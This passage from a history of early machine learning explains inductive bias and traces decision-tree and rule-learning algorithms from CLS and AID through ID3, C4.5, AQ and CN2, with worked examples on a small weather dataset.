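5. So agreement with the examples cannot settle the new morning, and the program needs an inductive bias to do better than guess.

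S becomes a list of the nine suitable mornings, and G becomes "anything except the five unsuitable ones". The two meet only when the program has seen all 36 mornings and has nothing left to predict. Asking questions does not help, because each answer settles only one morning.

A bias can restrict the language, as the "and" clauses do, or it can rank the hypotheses within a language, as Quinlan's preference for simple rules does. A learner whose language is restricted to 145 of the 69 billion concepts can converge after five examples because the language rules out nearly all of the concepts in advance.

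The argument still holds if we drop the second premise and let the learner give each hypothesis a probability, rejecting none outright. If it gives all 2³⁶ concepts the same probability, each unseen morning has an even chance of being suitable, as before. If it gives them different probabilities, those differences are a bias in Mitchell's sense. The argument is sound, but it proves only that a learner needs some bias and doesn't help in choosing one. If every concept were equally likely to be the right one, every bias would average 11 correct answers on the 22 unseen mornings, so a bias is useful only if it suits the concepts that the program will meet.

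### What can justify a bias

Mitchell suggested several legitimate grounds for preferring one hypothesis to another. One is knowledge of the subject, such as the chemistry that guided Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned how molecules break apart. Another is the intended use of the rule. If accepting a bad case would do serious harm, the learner should prefer a specific hypothesis to a general one. A third is knowledge of where the examples come from. Winston's program could draw a firm conclusion from a single near miss only because it assumed that a helpful teacher had chosen the example. Mitchell also listed simplicity, generality, and analogy with concepts learned earlier.

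Much of a program's bias lay in its vocabulary, where it was easy to overlook. Winston's program also learned the concept of a column, at first from stacks of three blocks. When the teacher then showed it a column of four, it searched for the smallest class containing both "three" and "four". The only such class in its memory was "integer", so it generalised to columns of any number of blocks. Minsky and Papert asked whether this was too rash a generalisation from so few examples, and thought the answer depended on too many other things. The generalisation is right for columns, but it would have been wrong for a concept such as "a stack of three or four", which fits the same examples.

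People have similar biases. McGlynn cites a 1960 experiment by Earl Hunt and Carl Hovland in which several rules fitted the same examples. People offered "and" rules and rules about relations more often than "or" rules. Another experimenter showed that training could change the preference for "and" rules. *A logical framework to study concept-learning biases* (2021) reported a similar effect in 100 people recruited online. After several trials in which certain features gave concise rules, the participants tended to use those features again when other descriptions fitted equally well.

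These experiments show that learners can acquire a bias from experience, but not that the bias is correct. Earlier concepts are a guide to the next one only if it resembles them, and that is again an assumption that goes beyond the data. Hume made the same point about the assumption that the future will be like the past. Gordon and desJardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, treat the choice of a bias as itself a search through a space of possible biases. A program can carry out that search, but it needs some basis for preferring one bias to another.

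A program with a fixed language cannot learn a concept that the language cannot describe. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, therefore proposed a framework in which the program extends its language automatically, using several sources of knowledge to recommend additions. An empty version space, like the one after row 6, is a natural time to try a richer language, but it doesn't show whether to add an "or" between clauses or a new attribute. It is also possible that the language was adequate and somebody had mislabelled row 6.

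## Decision trees, from Hunt's concept learning to ID3

Candidate elimination failed on the Saturday mornings because no single "and" clause fits them. A decision tree can express any concept over the same attributes. To classify a morning, one follows the branches from the test at the top, the *root*, to a *leaf*, which names the class. Each path from the root to a leaf marked P is an "and" clause, so a tree is another way of writing a DNF. Usually many trees fit the same examples, and a tree-building program's bias is how it chooses among them. Psychologists and survey researchers developed such programs independently.

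### Psychologists and survey researchers

Around 1960 the psychologists Carl Hovland and Earl Hunt began using a computer to model how people learn concepts. Hunt, Janet Marin and Philip Stone developed this work into the Concept Learning System, or CLS, and published it in *Experiments in Induction* (1966). Each test in a CLS tree had the form "attribute A has value V", with one branch for true and one for false. According to Quinlan, CLS tried to keep down both the cost of measuring attributes and the cost of putting an object in the wrong class. A doctor faces both costs when choosing between a cheap blood test and an expensive scan. CLS explored the possible trees to a fixed depth, much as Samuel's program explored lines of play. It then chose the test that promised the lowest cost, moved down one level and searched again. It could find subtle patterns, but a deep search took a lot of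 computation.

The survey researchers, James Morgan and John Sonquist of the University of Michigan, wanted to find *interactions*, cases in which the effect of one attribute depends on another, as humidity matters on sunny mornings but not on overcast ones. *Brief history of classification and regression trees* (Loh, 2015) calls their 1963 program, Automatic Interaction Detection (AID), the first regression tree algorithm. A regression tree predicts a number instead of a class. AID divides the data in two, then divides each part again, each time choosing the division that most reduces the sum of squared distances from the group averages. Its prediction for a person is the average of that person's final group. Suppose four people earn 10, 12, 30 and 32. Their average is 21 and the sum of squares is 404. If education separates the first two from the last two, the averages become 11 and 31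 and the sum falls to 4.

In *Searching for Structure* (1973), Sonquist, Baker and Morgan wrote that the program simulated what researchers had long done with data, "but with prestated strategy and in a reproducible way". The program also needed a rule for when to stop splitting, because people's answers vary by chance and almost any division of a sample reduces the sum of squares a little. *History and Future of Binary Segmentation Programs*, a retrospective from Michigan, mentions a minimum group size and a test of significance as remedies. It also credits William Belson with proposing a similar approach for marketing in England in 1959.

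Leo Breiman, Jerome Friedman, Richard Olshen and Charles Stone extended the statistical work in *Classification and Regression Trees* (1984), known as CART after its program. They worked independently of Hunt's successors but arrived at much the same way of growing a tree. The two groups differed at first in their data. The statisticians started with survey answers, which contain chance variation, so they had to deal with it from the beginning. Ross Quinlan, who had been Hunt's doctoral student, started with chess, which has no chance variation.

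### Michie's endgame problem

In Mitchell's 2026 lecture, Quinlan recalled that he had learned about decision trees from Hunt and then put them at the back of his mind "for fifteen years or so". While on sabbatical at Stanford, he said, he sat in on a course on learning given by Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence. Michie challenged the class to have a program decide whether the knight's side in a chess ending with king and rook against king and knight was lost within a fixed number of ply. The program could use only features of the position, such as whether certain pieces stood in line, and could not look ahead.

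Quinlan wrote ID3 with Hunt's trees in mind. It solved the problem "up to about ninety five percent", he recalled, and he got it to a hundred percent the next year. Unlike CLS, ID3 ignores costs and does not look ahead through possible subtrees. It gives each value of an attribute its own branch and chooses each test by a single calculation. The first programs in the series used what Quinlan called a "seat-of-the-pants" formula to choose tests. Peter Gacs suggested the measure from information theory that replaced it.

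### Entropy and information gain

Take a collection with p objects of class P and n of class N. Its *entropy*, measured in bits, is:

I(p, n) = −(p/(p+n)) · log₂(p/(p+n)) − (n/(p+n)) · log₂(n/(p+n))

Entropy is the average number of bits an efficient code needs to report one object's class. It is 1 when the two classes are equally common and 0 when only one is present. Of the fourteen Saturday mornings, nine are in class P and five in class N, so I(9, 5) = 0.940 bits.

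A test divides the collection into groups. The test's *information gain* is the entropy before the test minus the average entropy of the groups, each weighted by its size. For outlook, the five sunny mornings (two P, three N) have entropy 0.971, the four overcast ones 0, and the five rainy ones (three P, two N) 0.971. The weighted average is (5/14) · 0.971 + (4/14) · 0 + (5/14) · 0.971 = 0.694, so the gain is 0.940 − 0.694 = 0.246.

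| Attribute | P and N in each branch | Average entropy left | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlook | sunny 2, 3; overcast 4, 0; rain 3, 2 | 0.69 | 0.246 |
| Humidity | high 3, 4; normal 6, 1 | 0.79 | 0.151 |
| Windy | false 6, 2; true 3, 3 | 0.89 | 0.048 |
| Temperature | hot 2, 2; mild 4, 2; cool 3, 1 | 0.91 | 0.029 |

ID3 puts outlook at the root and repeats the calculation inside each branch that still contains both classes. Among the sunny mornings humidity gains the full 0.971 bits, temperature 0.571 and windy 0.020. Among the rainy ones windy gains 0.971. The overcast branch needs no test. The finished tree has eight nodes:

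```
outlook
├── sunny: humidity
│     ├── high: N
│     └── normal: P
├── overcast: P
└── rain: windy
      ├── true: N
      └── false: P
```

The three paths to P match the three clauses of the rule in the first section. ID3 produced these paths without being given the rule or evaluating the tree as a whole.

### Windows

For large tables, Quinlan put this procedure in a loop. ID3 picks a random subset of the examples, called the *window*, and builds a tree that fits it. It then classifies all the other examples with that tree, adds some of the misclassified ones to the window, and builds a new tree. It repeats these steps until the tree makes no errors.

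The Saturday morning data set is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the first window contains rows 8, 9, 11 and 14. Humidity separates these rows perfectly, so the first tree has a single test that classifies high humidity as N and normal humidity as P. That tree gets rows 3, 4, 6 and 12 wrong, and adding them brings the window to eight rows. Outlook now has the highest gain, and ID3 produces the tree drawn above. This tree also classifies the remaining six rows correctly, so the loop ends.

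Quinlan reported that a few rounds were enough for training sets of up to 30,000 objects with as many as 50 attributes, and that the loop was usually faster than building a tree from the whole training set at once. Richard O'Keefe pointed out in 1983 that the loop is not guaranteed to finish unless the window can grow to include the whole training set, but Quinlan had not yet met a case where this mattered.

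### Was it only compression?

ID3 made a strong impression at the 1980 workshop in Pittsburgh. Mitchell recalled that it "blew me away" because he had not thought of looking at all the data at once. Dietterich remembered Quinlan's return to plain lists of attribute values as outrageous, at a time when everybody else believed that a serious program needed logic with relations. But looking back, Dietterich also told Mitchell that ID3 "was lossless compression. It was not inductive learning."

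This is a fair description of Quinlan's work on complete endgame tables, though much of the shrinking took place before ID3 ran. In one of his chess tasks, 49 yes-or-no attributes, which a person had to invent, reduced 1.4 million positions to 715 distinct descriptions, or about two thousand positions per description. ID3 then reduced the 715 descriptions to a tree of about 150 nodes.

Quinlan's experiments show why the remark is wrong as a judgment of the algorithm. He trained ID3 on a random fifth of the descriptions and tested it on the rest.

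| Task | Distinct descriptions | Nodes in a correct tree | Accuracy on unseen descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, 49 attributes | 715 | about 150 | over 84% |
| The same domain, 39 attributes | 551 | similar | almost identical |
| A simpler domain | 1,987 | 48 | 98% |

In the first task, always guessing the more common class would be right 65 per cent of the time. A correct tree for that task has about 75 leaves, and the 143 training examples amount to fewer than two per leaf, so 84 per cent is a respectable score. The window loop is also evidence that the trees generalize, because if a tree built from a window did not help classify the examples outside it, nearly every window would have to grow until it included most of the table.

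The compression also sometimes lost information. Verhoef and Wesselius (1987) re-examined Quinlan's two-ply endgame and found that some attributes needed a more precise definition, some were sometimes irrelevant, and the tree itself contained errors. Their corrected tree settled every position. ID3 can guarantee that its tree matches the table it receives, but a mistake in how the table describes the chess positions carries over into the tree.

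### Noise

Outside chess, tables contain errors, which Quinlan called *noise*. He gave two examples from the Saturday mornings. If someone records the outlook of row 1 as overcast, it has the same description as row 3 but the opposite class, and no tree can fit both. If someone marks row 3 as N by mistake, a perfect tree still exists, but the smallest one has twelve nodes instead of eight, and the extra four serve only to explain the mistake. (ID3 would not even find that tree. After the one wrong label, humidity gains 0.258 bits and outlook only 0.060, so the root changes.)

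A program that tolerates noise must therefore know when to stop testing. The gain itself is no help, since an attribute filled in by tossing coins will nearly always show some gain. Quinlan tried requiring a minimum gain, but any threshold high enough to exclude useless attributes also excluded useful ones. He had more success with the chi-square test, a standard statistical test of whether two properties are related:

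1. Suppose that the attribute has nothing to do with the class. Each branch should then contain P and N in the same proportions as the whole collection.
2. Work out the number of each class that this predicts for every branch.
3. Square the difference between each actual number and its prediction, divide by the prediction, and add up the results.
4. Allow the attribute only if the total is too large to be a plausible accident, for example at the 99 per cent level.

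For outlook, step 2 predicts 3.2 P and 1.8 N among the sunny mornings, while the actual counts are 2 and 3. The total over all three branches is 3.5, below the 9.2 required at the 99 per cent level. An irrelevant attribute would score at least this high about one time in six. None of the other attributes passes either, so the cautious program would draw no tree and classify every morning as P. The predicted numbers are too small for the test to be reliable here, as Quinlan warned they could be. Even so, the example shows how much the perfect tree depended on the assumption that every row was right, since fourteen mornings are very little evidence without it.

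When ID3 stops early, a leaf may hold objects of both classes. Quinlan considered labelling such a leaf with a probability, say 0.8 for class P, or with the majority class. The majority label gave fewer errors, and he kept it.

He tested the modified program on the 551 chess descriptions. At a noise level of 10 per cent, each affected value had a one-in-ten chance of being replaced by a random value, which could be the correct one. He built a tree from the noisy table, then counted its errors on a new noisy copy of the same objects. He averaged the results over twenty runs.

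| Noise level | Errors, noise in the most sensitive attribute | Errors, noise in all attributes | Errors, noise in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3% | 11.9% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 2.5% | 18.9% | 5.5% |
| 20% | 4.6% | 27.8% | 9.9% |
| 40% | 7.6% | 30.3% | 18.1% |
| 60% | 9.4% | 27.5% | 26.4% |
| 100% | 10.8% | 25.9% | 49.6% |

The errors in the middle column are high, but with 39 yes-or-no attributes, a noise level of 5 per cent already means about one wrong value in every description. The errors peak and then fall as noise increases. At moderate noise, ID3 still finds attributes that pass the test, but its tree does little better than guessing each class in proportion to its frequency. If three quarters of the objects are P, such guessing is wrong 37.5 per cent of the time. At very high noise, no attribute passes, so ID3 calls everything P and is wrong only 25 per cent of the time.

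A correct tree built from clean data classified very noisy objects less accurately than an imperfect tree built from similarly noisy data. Removing noise from the attributes in the training examples is therefore a mistake if the same level of noise will be present when the tree is used.

In these experiments, ID3 no longer performs lossless compression, because by design it leaves some training examples misclassified. The experiments do not measure performance on unfamiliar objects, because the test objects were the training objects with new errors.

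Quinlan also needed a method for handling missing values. Filling each gap with the most common value was wrong 27 to 40 per cent of the time on three important attributes, and building a separate tree to predict the missing value was still wrong about a fifth of the time. He instead split the object into fractions and sent one down each branch. For a morning with high humidity, no wind and an unknown outlook, five fourteenths goes down the sunny branch and reaches N. The other nine fourteenths, four overcast and five rainy, reaches P, so the morning is classified as P. With a tenth of all values missing, both in training and in use, trees built this way classified nearly 90 per cent of objects correctly.

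### Attributes with too many values

Ivan Bratko's group in Ljubljana, which wrote a descendant of ID3 called Assistant, found a different fault. In one medical task the program chose the patient's age, divided into nine ranges, but specialists thought other attributes mattered more. The group suspected that information gain favours attributes with many values. Quinlan confirmed this by showing that splitting one value into two can never lower the gain and nearly always raises it.

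Adding the row number to the Saturday table as a fifth attribute shows the fault. Each of its fourteen branches contains a single morning, so no entropy is left and the gain is 0.940 bits, the highest possible. ID3 would put the row number at the root, and the tree could not classify a fifteenth morning.

Assistant's remedy was to allow only two branches per test, dividing the attribute's values into two groups. This gave smaller and more accurate trees, but people found them harder to understand. Finding the best division is also slow, because 20 values can be divided in 524,287 ways. Quinlan's remedy, the *gain ratio*, divides the gain by the entropy of the attribute's values, which is the information one gets from learning the value, regardless of class. Outlook splits the mornings 5, 4 and 5, with an entropy of 1.578 bits, so its ratio is 0.246/1.578 = 0.156. Humidity splits them 7 and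 7, with an entropy of exactly 1 bit, so its ratio is 0.151 and Outlook's lead is now narrow. To avoid choosing an attribute merely because the divisor is tiny, Quinlan considered only attributes with at least average gain.

The gain ratio only partly corrects this bias. The row number's values have an entropy of 3.807 bits, so its gain ratio is 0.247, and it would still be chosen. A person has to recognize that the row number does not describe the weather. On the 551 chess descriptions, where every attribute has two values and this bias cannot arise, the gain ratio nevertheless cut the tree to 143 nodes, from a previous best of 175.

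### Pruning and C4.5

A stopping rule evaluates each test before the tests that might follow it are known. CART instead grows a tree that is too large and then cuts it back, which is called *pruning*. It removes branches to minimise the number of errors plus a fixed penalty for each leaf. To set the penalty, it repeatedly holds back part of the data and checks which size of tree does best on that part.

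Quinlan also worked on pruning. C4.5, the successor to ID3 that he published as a book and program in 1993, uses a pruning method that needs no held-back data. A leaf that makes no errors on its training examples will probably make some on new ones, and the fewer the training examples, the weaker the evidence that its error rate is low. C4.5 therefore gives each leaf a pessimistic error rate, the highest rate that would still give a 25 per cent chance of so few training errors. For a leaf with n examples and no errors, this is 1 − 0.25^(1/n), or 0.75 for one example and 0.50 for two.

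The twelve-node tree for the mislabelled row 3 shows how it works. In that tree, the overcast branch tests humidity and then wind, to separate row 3 from the other three overcast mornings. It ends in three leaves, with two, one and one examples:

- If the branch stays, the expected number of errors is 2 × 0.50 + 0.75 + 0.75 = 2.5.
- If a single leaf marked P replaces it, that leaf has four examples and one error. Its pessimistic rate is 0.54, which gives 4 × 0.54, or about 2.2.

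The single leaf is better, so C4.5 cuts the branch and recovers the original eight-node tree. The same calculation keeps the tests on humidity and wind elsewhere in the tree, although the chi-square test would have ruled out the test on outlook and everything below it. Quinlan admitted that his use of confidence limits was not statistically rigorous, because the formula treats the training examples as a random sample even though the tree was fitted to them. The justification for the method is that it works well in practice.

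C4.5 also handles numerical attributes by sorting the values that occur and considering a threshold between each neighbouring pair. *Improved Use of Continuous Attributes in C4.5* (1996) notes that a threshold can be skipped if all the examples with the two neighbouring values belong to the same class, because it cannot be the best one.

### What a greedy program misses

ID3 is *greedy*, meaning that it chooses the test with the best immediate result and never revises that choice. It can fail on exclusive-or, as the perceptron does, though for a different reason. Suppose an object is P when exactly one of A and B is true, and all four combinations are equally common. After a test on either A or B, each branch is still half P and half N, so the gain is zero. Any irrelevant attribute that happens to be slightly uneven between the classes has a higher gain, and ID3 will test it first. With the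 chi-square test, ID3 would stop at the root. A tree can express exclusive-or with three tests, and CLS, with a two-level lookahead, could have found it.

In 1976, Laurent Hyafil and Ronald Rivest gave a good reason not to insist on the best tree. They proved that a closely related problem, finding the tree that identifies each of a set of objects with the fewest tests on average, is NP-complete, as is fitting weights to a small network. By contrast, the computation ID3 needs grows in proportion to the number of examples times the number of attributes times the number of tests in the tree.

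Even the smallest tree can be a clumsy description. Consider the rule "(A and B) or (C and D)". A tree that starts with A must test C and D when A is false, and again when A is true but B is false. Each further clause of this kind doubles the repetition, and a rule with ten such clauses needs a tree with at least 1,024 leaves marked N. The tree also requires the value of A even when C and D are both true, which is enough to satisfy the rule. Cendrowska (1987), in *PRISM*, objected that expert systems built with ID3 often made users supply irrelevant information in this way, and blamed the method of induction itself.

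Quinlan conceded that experts who saw trees for their own subject often recognised little in them, although trees were supposed to be easier to read than a set of weights. In *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, Shapiro (1983) had the expert first divide the problem into smaller questions and then ran the program on each. In one case this turned a large, opaque tree into a hierarchy of nine small ones, all of which an expert could understand. However, the expert must supply much of the structure the program was meant to discover. Quinlan instead converted finished trees into separate if-then rules. He reported in *Generating Production Rules from Decision Trees* (1987) that the rules were usually simpler than the tree and more accurate on unseen cases.

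### Trees in use

Companies adopted decision trees early. Westinghouse credited a commercial descendant of ID3 with raising revenue by more than ten million dollars a year in a fuel-enrichment application. Mitchell thinks that by 2010 decision trees were probably among the most widely used methods in commercial machine learning.

Most current systems combine hundreds of trees. A *random forest* grows each tree from a different random sample of the data and combines their votes. In *boosting*, each new tree corrects the errors left by earlier ones. For years boosted trees were the leading method for tabular data, the rows and columns of ordinary databases. But in January 2025, Noah Hollmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables, did better than tuned boosted trees on data sets of up to 10,000 examples. Such pre-trained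 networks also led on small data sets in TabArena, a public benchmark started the same year. Boosted trees were still competitive on larger ones, with other neural networks catching up when they had more computing time and several models to average.

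## Learning rules and decision lists

Quinlan grew a decision tree and then converted it into if-then rules, but other programs learned rules directly. Much of the demand for learned rules came from *expert systems*, programs that reason from a specialist's knowledge, usually stored as rules.

### The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built expert systems by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge in logical form, as Dietterich told Mitchell. The best known, MYCIN, diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood. The interviews were slow because specialists often recognise a case at once but cannot explain how, as Samuel had found with checkers players. In *The Multi-Purpose Incremental Learning System AQ15*, Michalski, Mozetic and colleagues (1986) called this process the major bottleneck in building any AI system. They proposed asking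 experts only for examples of their decisions and having a program work out the rules.

In a small study, *Classification Accuracy*, Ben-David and Mandel (1995) measured how hard it is for people to write rules that reproduce their own judgements. They asked business students to grade a hundred imaginary lecturers on a five-point scale and then to write rules that would give the same grades. Most students finished grading in under twenty minutes, but the rules took most of them over an hour, and only 14 of the 39 who had graded completed them to their own satisfaction. For each of the 14, a neural network trained on 70 per cent of the student's grades predicted the rest better than the student's rules did. The average squared error was 0.32 for the networks and 1.27 for the rules. However, the students were not experts, and their rules were first drafts, which the builders of an expert system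 would have revised.

Dietterich remembers that Edward Feigenbaum, who headed the Stanford group, was not really interested in machine learning and saw the task as getting knowledge into the computer.

### Meta-DENDRAL

Feigenbaum's group had also written DENDRAL, which works out the structure of an organic molecule from its mass spectrum. A mass spectrometer breaks molecules into charged fragments and records their masses. To interpret the record, DENDRAL needed rules about which bonds break, and for many families of molecules chemists did not have them. Bruce Buchanan and his colleagues wrote Meta-DENDRAL to learn such rules from molecules of known structure. Each rule describes a pattern of atoms and bonds and names the bonds in it that are likely to break. The program worked in three stages:

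1. For each peak in a spectrum, list the breaks that could have produced a fragment of that mass. Built-in chemical assumptions, such as that double bonds do not break, keep the list short.
2. Start from a pattern that matches any bond, and add details about the neighbouring atoms as long as the evidence for the rule improves.
3. Merge rules that explain the same peaks, adjust rules that predict peaks nobody observed, and discard weak ones.

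The first stage was necessary because a spectrum shows a fragment's mass but not which bond broke. The program therefore had to label its own examples, and some labels were bound to be wrong.

Buchanan told Mitchell that fewer than a dozen spectra were enough to find the rules for one small class of steroids, the keto-androstanes. Buchanan's group published the rules in a refereed chemistry journal. To his knowledge, this was the first published scientific result produced by a symbolic learning program. A few examples were enough because the program had so much chemistry built in and a fixed vocabulary for describing atoms and bonds.

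### Covering the examples one clause at a time

Ryszard Michalski's AQ algorithm, first published in 1969, needs no theory of its subject. According to Dietterich, who was his student, Michalski was extending ideas from Karnaugh maps, grids on which engineers find short logical formulas for circuits. Clark and Niblett (1989), in *The CN2 Induction Algorithm*, set out a plain version of AQ. To describe a class:

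1. Pick an example of the class that no clause covers yet. This is the *seed*.
2. Start with a single candidate clause that has no conditions. As long as some candidate accepts a negative example, choose such an example and exclude it by adding a condition that the seed meets and the negative example does not. Try every such condition, and drop any candidate that is merely a narrower version of another.
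3. The remaining candidates form the *star*. Keep the best one, for instance the one that covers the most examples of the class.
4. Set aside the examples that this clause covers, and return to step 1 until none are left. The description is all the chosen clauses joined by "or".

The first seed is row 9 of the Saturday mornings, which was sunny and cool, with normal humidity and no wind. Row 1, an unsuitable morning, differs from it in humidity and temperature, so the candidates become "humidity normal" and "cool". Both still match row 6, another unsuitable morning, which was rainy and windy. Adding "sunny" or "no wind" to either candidate excludes row 6, giving the star four members.

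| Candidate | Suitable mornings covered |
|---|---|
| humidity normal and no wind | 5, 9, 10, 13 |
| humidity normal and sunny | 9, 11 |
| cool and no wind | 5, 9 |
| cool and sunny | 9 |

AQ keeps the first. With rows 12, 4 and 11 as later seeds, it can then add "overcast", "rain and no wind" and "sunny and humidity normal". These three clauses are the rule from the first section, and together they cover everything the first clause covers. The first clause looked best at the start but is therefore unnecessary, and AQ has no step that removes it. If row 12 had been the first seed and row 4 the second, AQ would have produced exactly the three-clause rule.

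The star is the boundary G that candidate elimination would reach from one positive example and all the negative ones. Candidate elimination failed on this table because one clause had to cover all nine suitable mornings, whereas each AQ clause has to cover only its seed. But a star can grow as large as G, so AQ keeps only a limited number of candidates at each step, a method known as *beam search*, and may discard the best clause.

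### Soybean diseases

AQ became widely known through a 1980 study, which Michalski and Chilausky (1999) later republished. It compared two sets of rules for diagnosing soybean diseases. One came from interviews with plant pathologists, and AQ11, a version of the algorithm, learned the other from cases that pathologists had diagnosed. The data covered 15 diseases and 35 attributes, such as the month, the rainfall and the condition of the leaves and seeds. AQ11 learned from 290 cases, and the test used another 340.

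Michalski, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, gave the results.

| | Rules from experts | Learned rules |
|---|---|---|
| First choice correct | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct disease among those offered | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of diseases offered | 2.90 | 2.64 |

The system calculated how well a plant matched each rule, and a partial match could be enough for a diagnosis. It offered the disease with the highest score and any others with similar scores. The learned rules were in disjunctive normal form, but the pathologists' knowledge did not fit that form well, so their rules had weights. Conditions they considered significant counted for 80 per cent of the score and confirmatory ones for 20 per cent. For example, a plant that meets all the significant conditions for powdery mildew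 and one of the two confirmatory ones scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Michalski and colleagues warned that such a score is not a probability.

### What the soybean result measured

The pathologists' own diagnoses served as the correct answers, so the study could not show that a program diagnosed soybean diseases better than they did. The 71.8 per cent measures how well interviews turned their skill into rules, and in that respect the study is good evidence for the bottleneck.

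Ben-David and Mandel pointed out that AQ11 started with knowledge taken from experts, so the experiment compared a mixture of both methods with interviews alone. The choice of training cases may also have helped AQ11. A program had picked the 290 cases because they differed from one another as much as possible, which left the more typical cases for the test.

Each set of rules had its own scoring formula and its own minimum score for a diagnosis, 0.65 for the expert rules and 0.8 for the learned ones. Michalski and colleagues had found these settings by experiment. If they experimented on the 340 test cases, both results are too favourable, though that would hardly account for a gap of 26 points. Uhrik (1982), in *PLANT/ds Revisited*, found that the system did not deal properly with incomplete descriptions of a plant, a fault that affected both sets of rules.

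The expert rules may have contained mistakes. Marion Edwards of the University of Buckingham examined them in a note, which Bloedorn (1992) passed on to the keepers of the data in *Soybean data explanation*. The printed expert rule for one root disease required less rain than normal, but in her copy of the data all ten test cases had more than normal. For a leaf disease, the expert rule required normal or heavier rain, while the learned rule required normal or lighter rain. Edwards could not reproduce the published results for the expert rules. But her copy also contained errors, including 144 plants recorded as having fallen over despite healthy stems, probably because somebody had swapped "yes" and "no".

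The learned rules' high score is easier to believe because a quite different program did about as well. *Large Soybean Database* (1988), the notes distributed with the data, reports 97.1 per cent for a learner based on weighted networks. This also suggests that these attributes made the diseases easy to tell apart, and that the rules' high score was not due to AQ alone.

Michalski wanted rules that were not only accurate but also understandable to people. One of the learned rules diagnoses purple seed stain if the leaves are normal and the seeds are abnormal but of normal size. These conditions may be enough to separate the disease from the others in the study, but a pathologist describing it would hardly leave out that the seeds are purple. The rule also has a longer clause, which does mention the colour.

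### Decision lists

The clauses of an AQ description can be read in any order. Ronald Rivest, a computer scientist at MIT, put the order to use. Rivest (1987), in *Learning Decision Lists*, defined a *decision list* as a series of pairs

(f₁, v₁), (f₂, v₂), …, (f_r, v_r)

in which each f is an "and" clause, each v is an answer, and the last clause is always true. The list classifies a case x by the first pair whose clause x satisfies. In a *k-decision list*, no clause has more than k tests. Rivest gave a greedy algorithm for finding a k-decision list that fits a set of examples:

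1. If no examples remain, stop.
2. Find a clause of at most k tests that some remaining examples satisfy, all of them of the same class. If there is none, report that no k-decision list fits.
3. Add the clause and that class to the end of the list.
4. Remove the examples that satisfy the clause, and return to step 1.

With k = 1, the algorithm fails on the Saturday mornings. At first only "overcast" picks out mornings of a single class, so the list begins with "overcast gives P" and rows 3, 7, 12 and 13 are removed. Both hot mornings among the remaining ten are unsuitable, so the second item is "hot gives N". Eight rows are left, and each test that accepts any of them accepts mornings of both classes.

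If the algorithm gets stuck, no list fits the whole table, so a different start would not have helped. To see why, suppose that some list does fit. Whatever rows the algorithm has removed, consider the first item of that list that applies to any remaining row. No earlier item applies to any remaining row, so the list gives the same answer for all the remaining rows that this item applies to. Since the list is correct, those rows all belong to one class, and the algorithm could have used that item's clause.

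With k = 2, the algorithm succeeds. One list that it can produce is:

- if sunny and humidity high, then N (rows 1, 2 and 8)
- otherwise, if rain and windy, then N (rows 6 and 14)
- otherwise, P

Rivest described such lists as a general pattern with exceptions. Here the pattern is that Saturday mornings are suitable, and there are two exceptions.

The algorithm is fast when k is small because there are few clauses to try. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, there are 801 clauses of at most two tests and 9,921 of at most three. Rivest also proved that k-decision lists are learnable by Valiant's standard, which means the list found is probably approximately correct. Finding the shortest list that fits is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Rivest suggested choosing the clause that accounts for the most examples at each step, much as ID3 picks the most informative test.

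### What a k-decision list can express

For the same k, decision lists can express everything that three older kinds of description can.

A DNF formula with at most k tests in each clause (k-DNF) can be written as a decision list. Each clause becomes a rule with the answer P, and the list ends with "otherwise, N".

A formula in *conjunctive normal form with at most k tests in each clause (k-CNF)* joins "or" clauses with "and", as in "(A or B) and (C or D)". This example is false exactly when A and B are both false or C and D are both false. The equivalent decision list is "not A and not B gives N; not C and not D gives N; otherwise, P". The same conversion works for any k-CNF formula.

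In a decision tree of depth *k*, each path to a leaf marked P has at most *k* tests, so the tree can be written as a *k*-DNF formula. ID3's tree for the Saturday mornings has depth 2, so an equivalent decision list with at most two tests per clause had to exist.

Decision lists can also express more. The list "A gives N; B gives P; C gives P; otherwise, N" means "not A, and either B or C". Its clauses have one test each, but no DNF or CNF limited to one test per clause expresses it. Rivest's general proof that lists can express more contained a false step. Kohavi and Benson (1993), in *Research Note on Decision Lists*, found a counterexample to that step and then proved a stronger result. Their concept has the same value as attribute A, except that the value is reversed when all the other attributes are true. A decision list of two-test clauses can handle the other attributes one at a time:

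- if A and not B, then P
- otherwise, if not A and not B, then N
- (the same two items for C, D and so on)
- otherwise, if A, then N
- otherwise, P

The case in which A is false and every other attribute is true is in the concept, but changing any one attribute removes it from the concept. A DNF clause that covers this case must therefore mention every attribute, however many there are.

Learning can even be easier in the larger language. Finding a DNF with at most two clauses that fits the examples is NP-hard if the clauses can be of any length. But every such DNF is equivalent to a CNF with two tests per clause, and so to a 2-decision list. The greedy algorithm can quickly find a 2-decision list that fits the examples, though it may not be equivalent to a DNF with two clauses.

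### Rules that tolerate mistakes

Both AQ and Rivest's algorithm look for rules that make no errors on the training examples, and Rivest listed noisy examples as an open problem. If somebody labels an unsuitable morning P by mistake, AQ may use it as a seed and produce a clause to cover it.

Deleting clauses is one remedy. Michalski and colleagues tested it with AQ15, a later version of AQ, on three sets of cancer patients from Ljubljana. They trained the program on 70 per cent of each set, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results of four trials. The full description for predicting whether breast cancer would return had 41 clauses and was right 66 per cent of the time. Keeping only the clause that covered the most examples in each class left two clauses and raised accuracy to 68 per cent. Five specialists averaged 64 per cent. But the cancer returned in only 85 of the 286 patients,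 so predicting "no recurrence" for everybody would be right 70 per cent of the time. Keeping one clause per class lowered accuracy from 39 to 29 per cent when the task was to locate a primary tumour among 22 possible sites.

Clark and Niblett, at the Turing Institute in Glasgow, changed the search itself. Their program, CN2, drops the seed and produces a decision list:

1. Start with a clause that accepts everything. Add every possible test to it, keep the best few results, and go on adding tests to those.
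2. Score each clause by the entropy of the classes among the examples it accepts, where lower is better. Remember the best clause that also passes a test of significance.
3. Add that clause to the list, with the most common class among the examples it accepts, and remove those examples.
4. When no clause passes the test, end with the most common class as the default.

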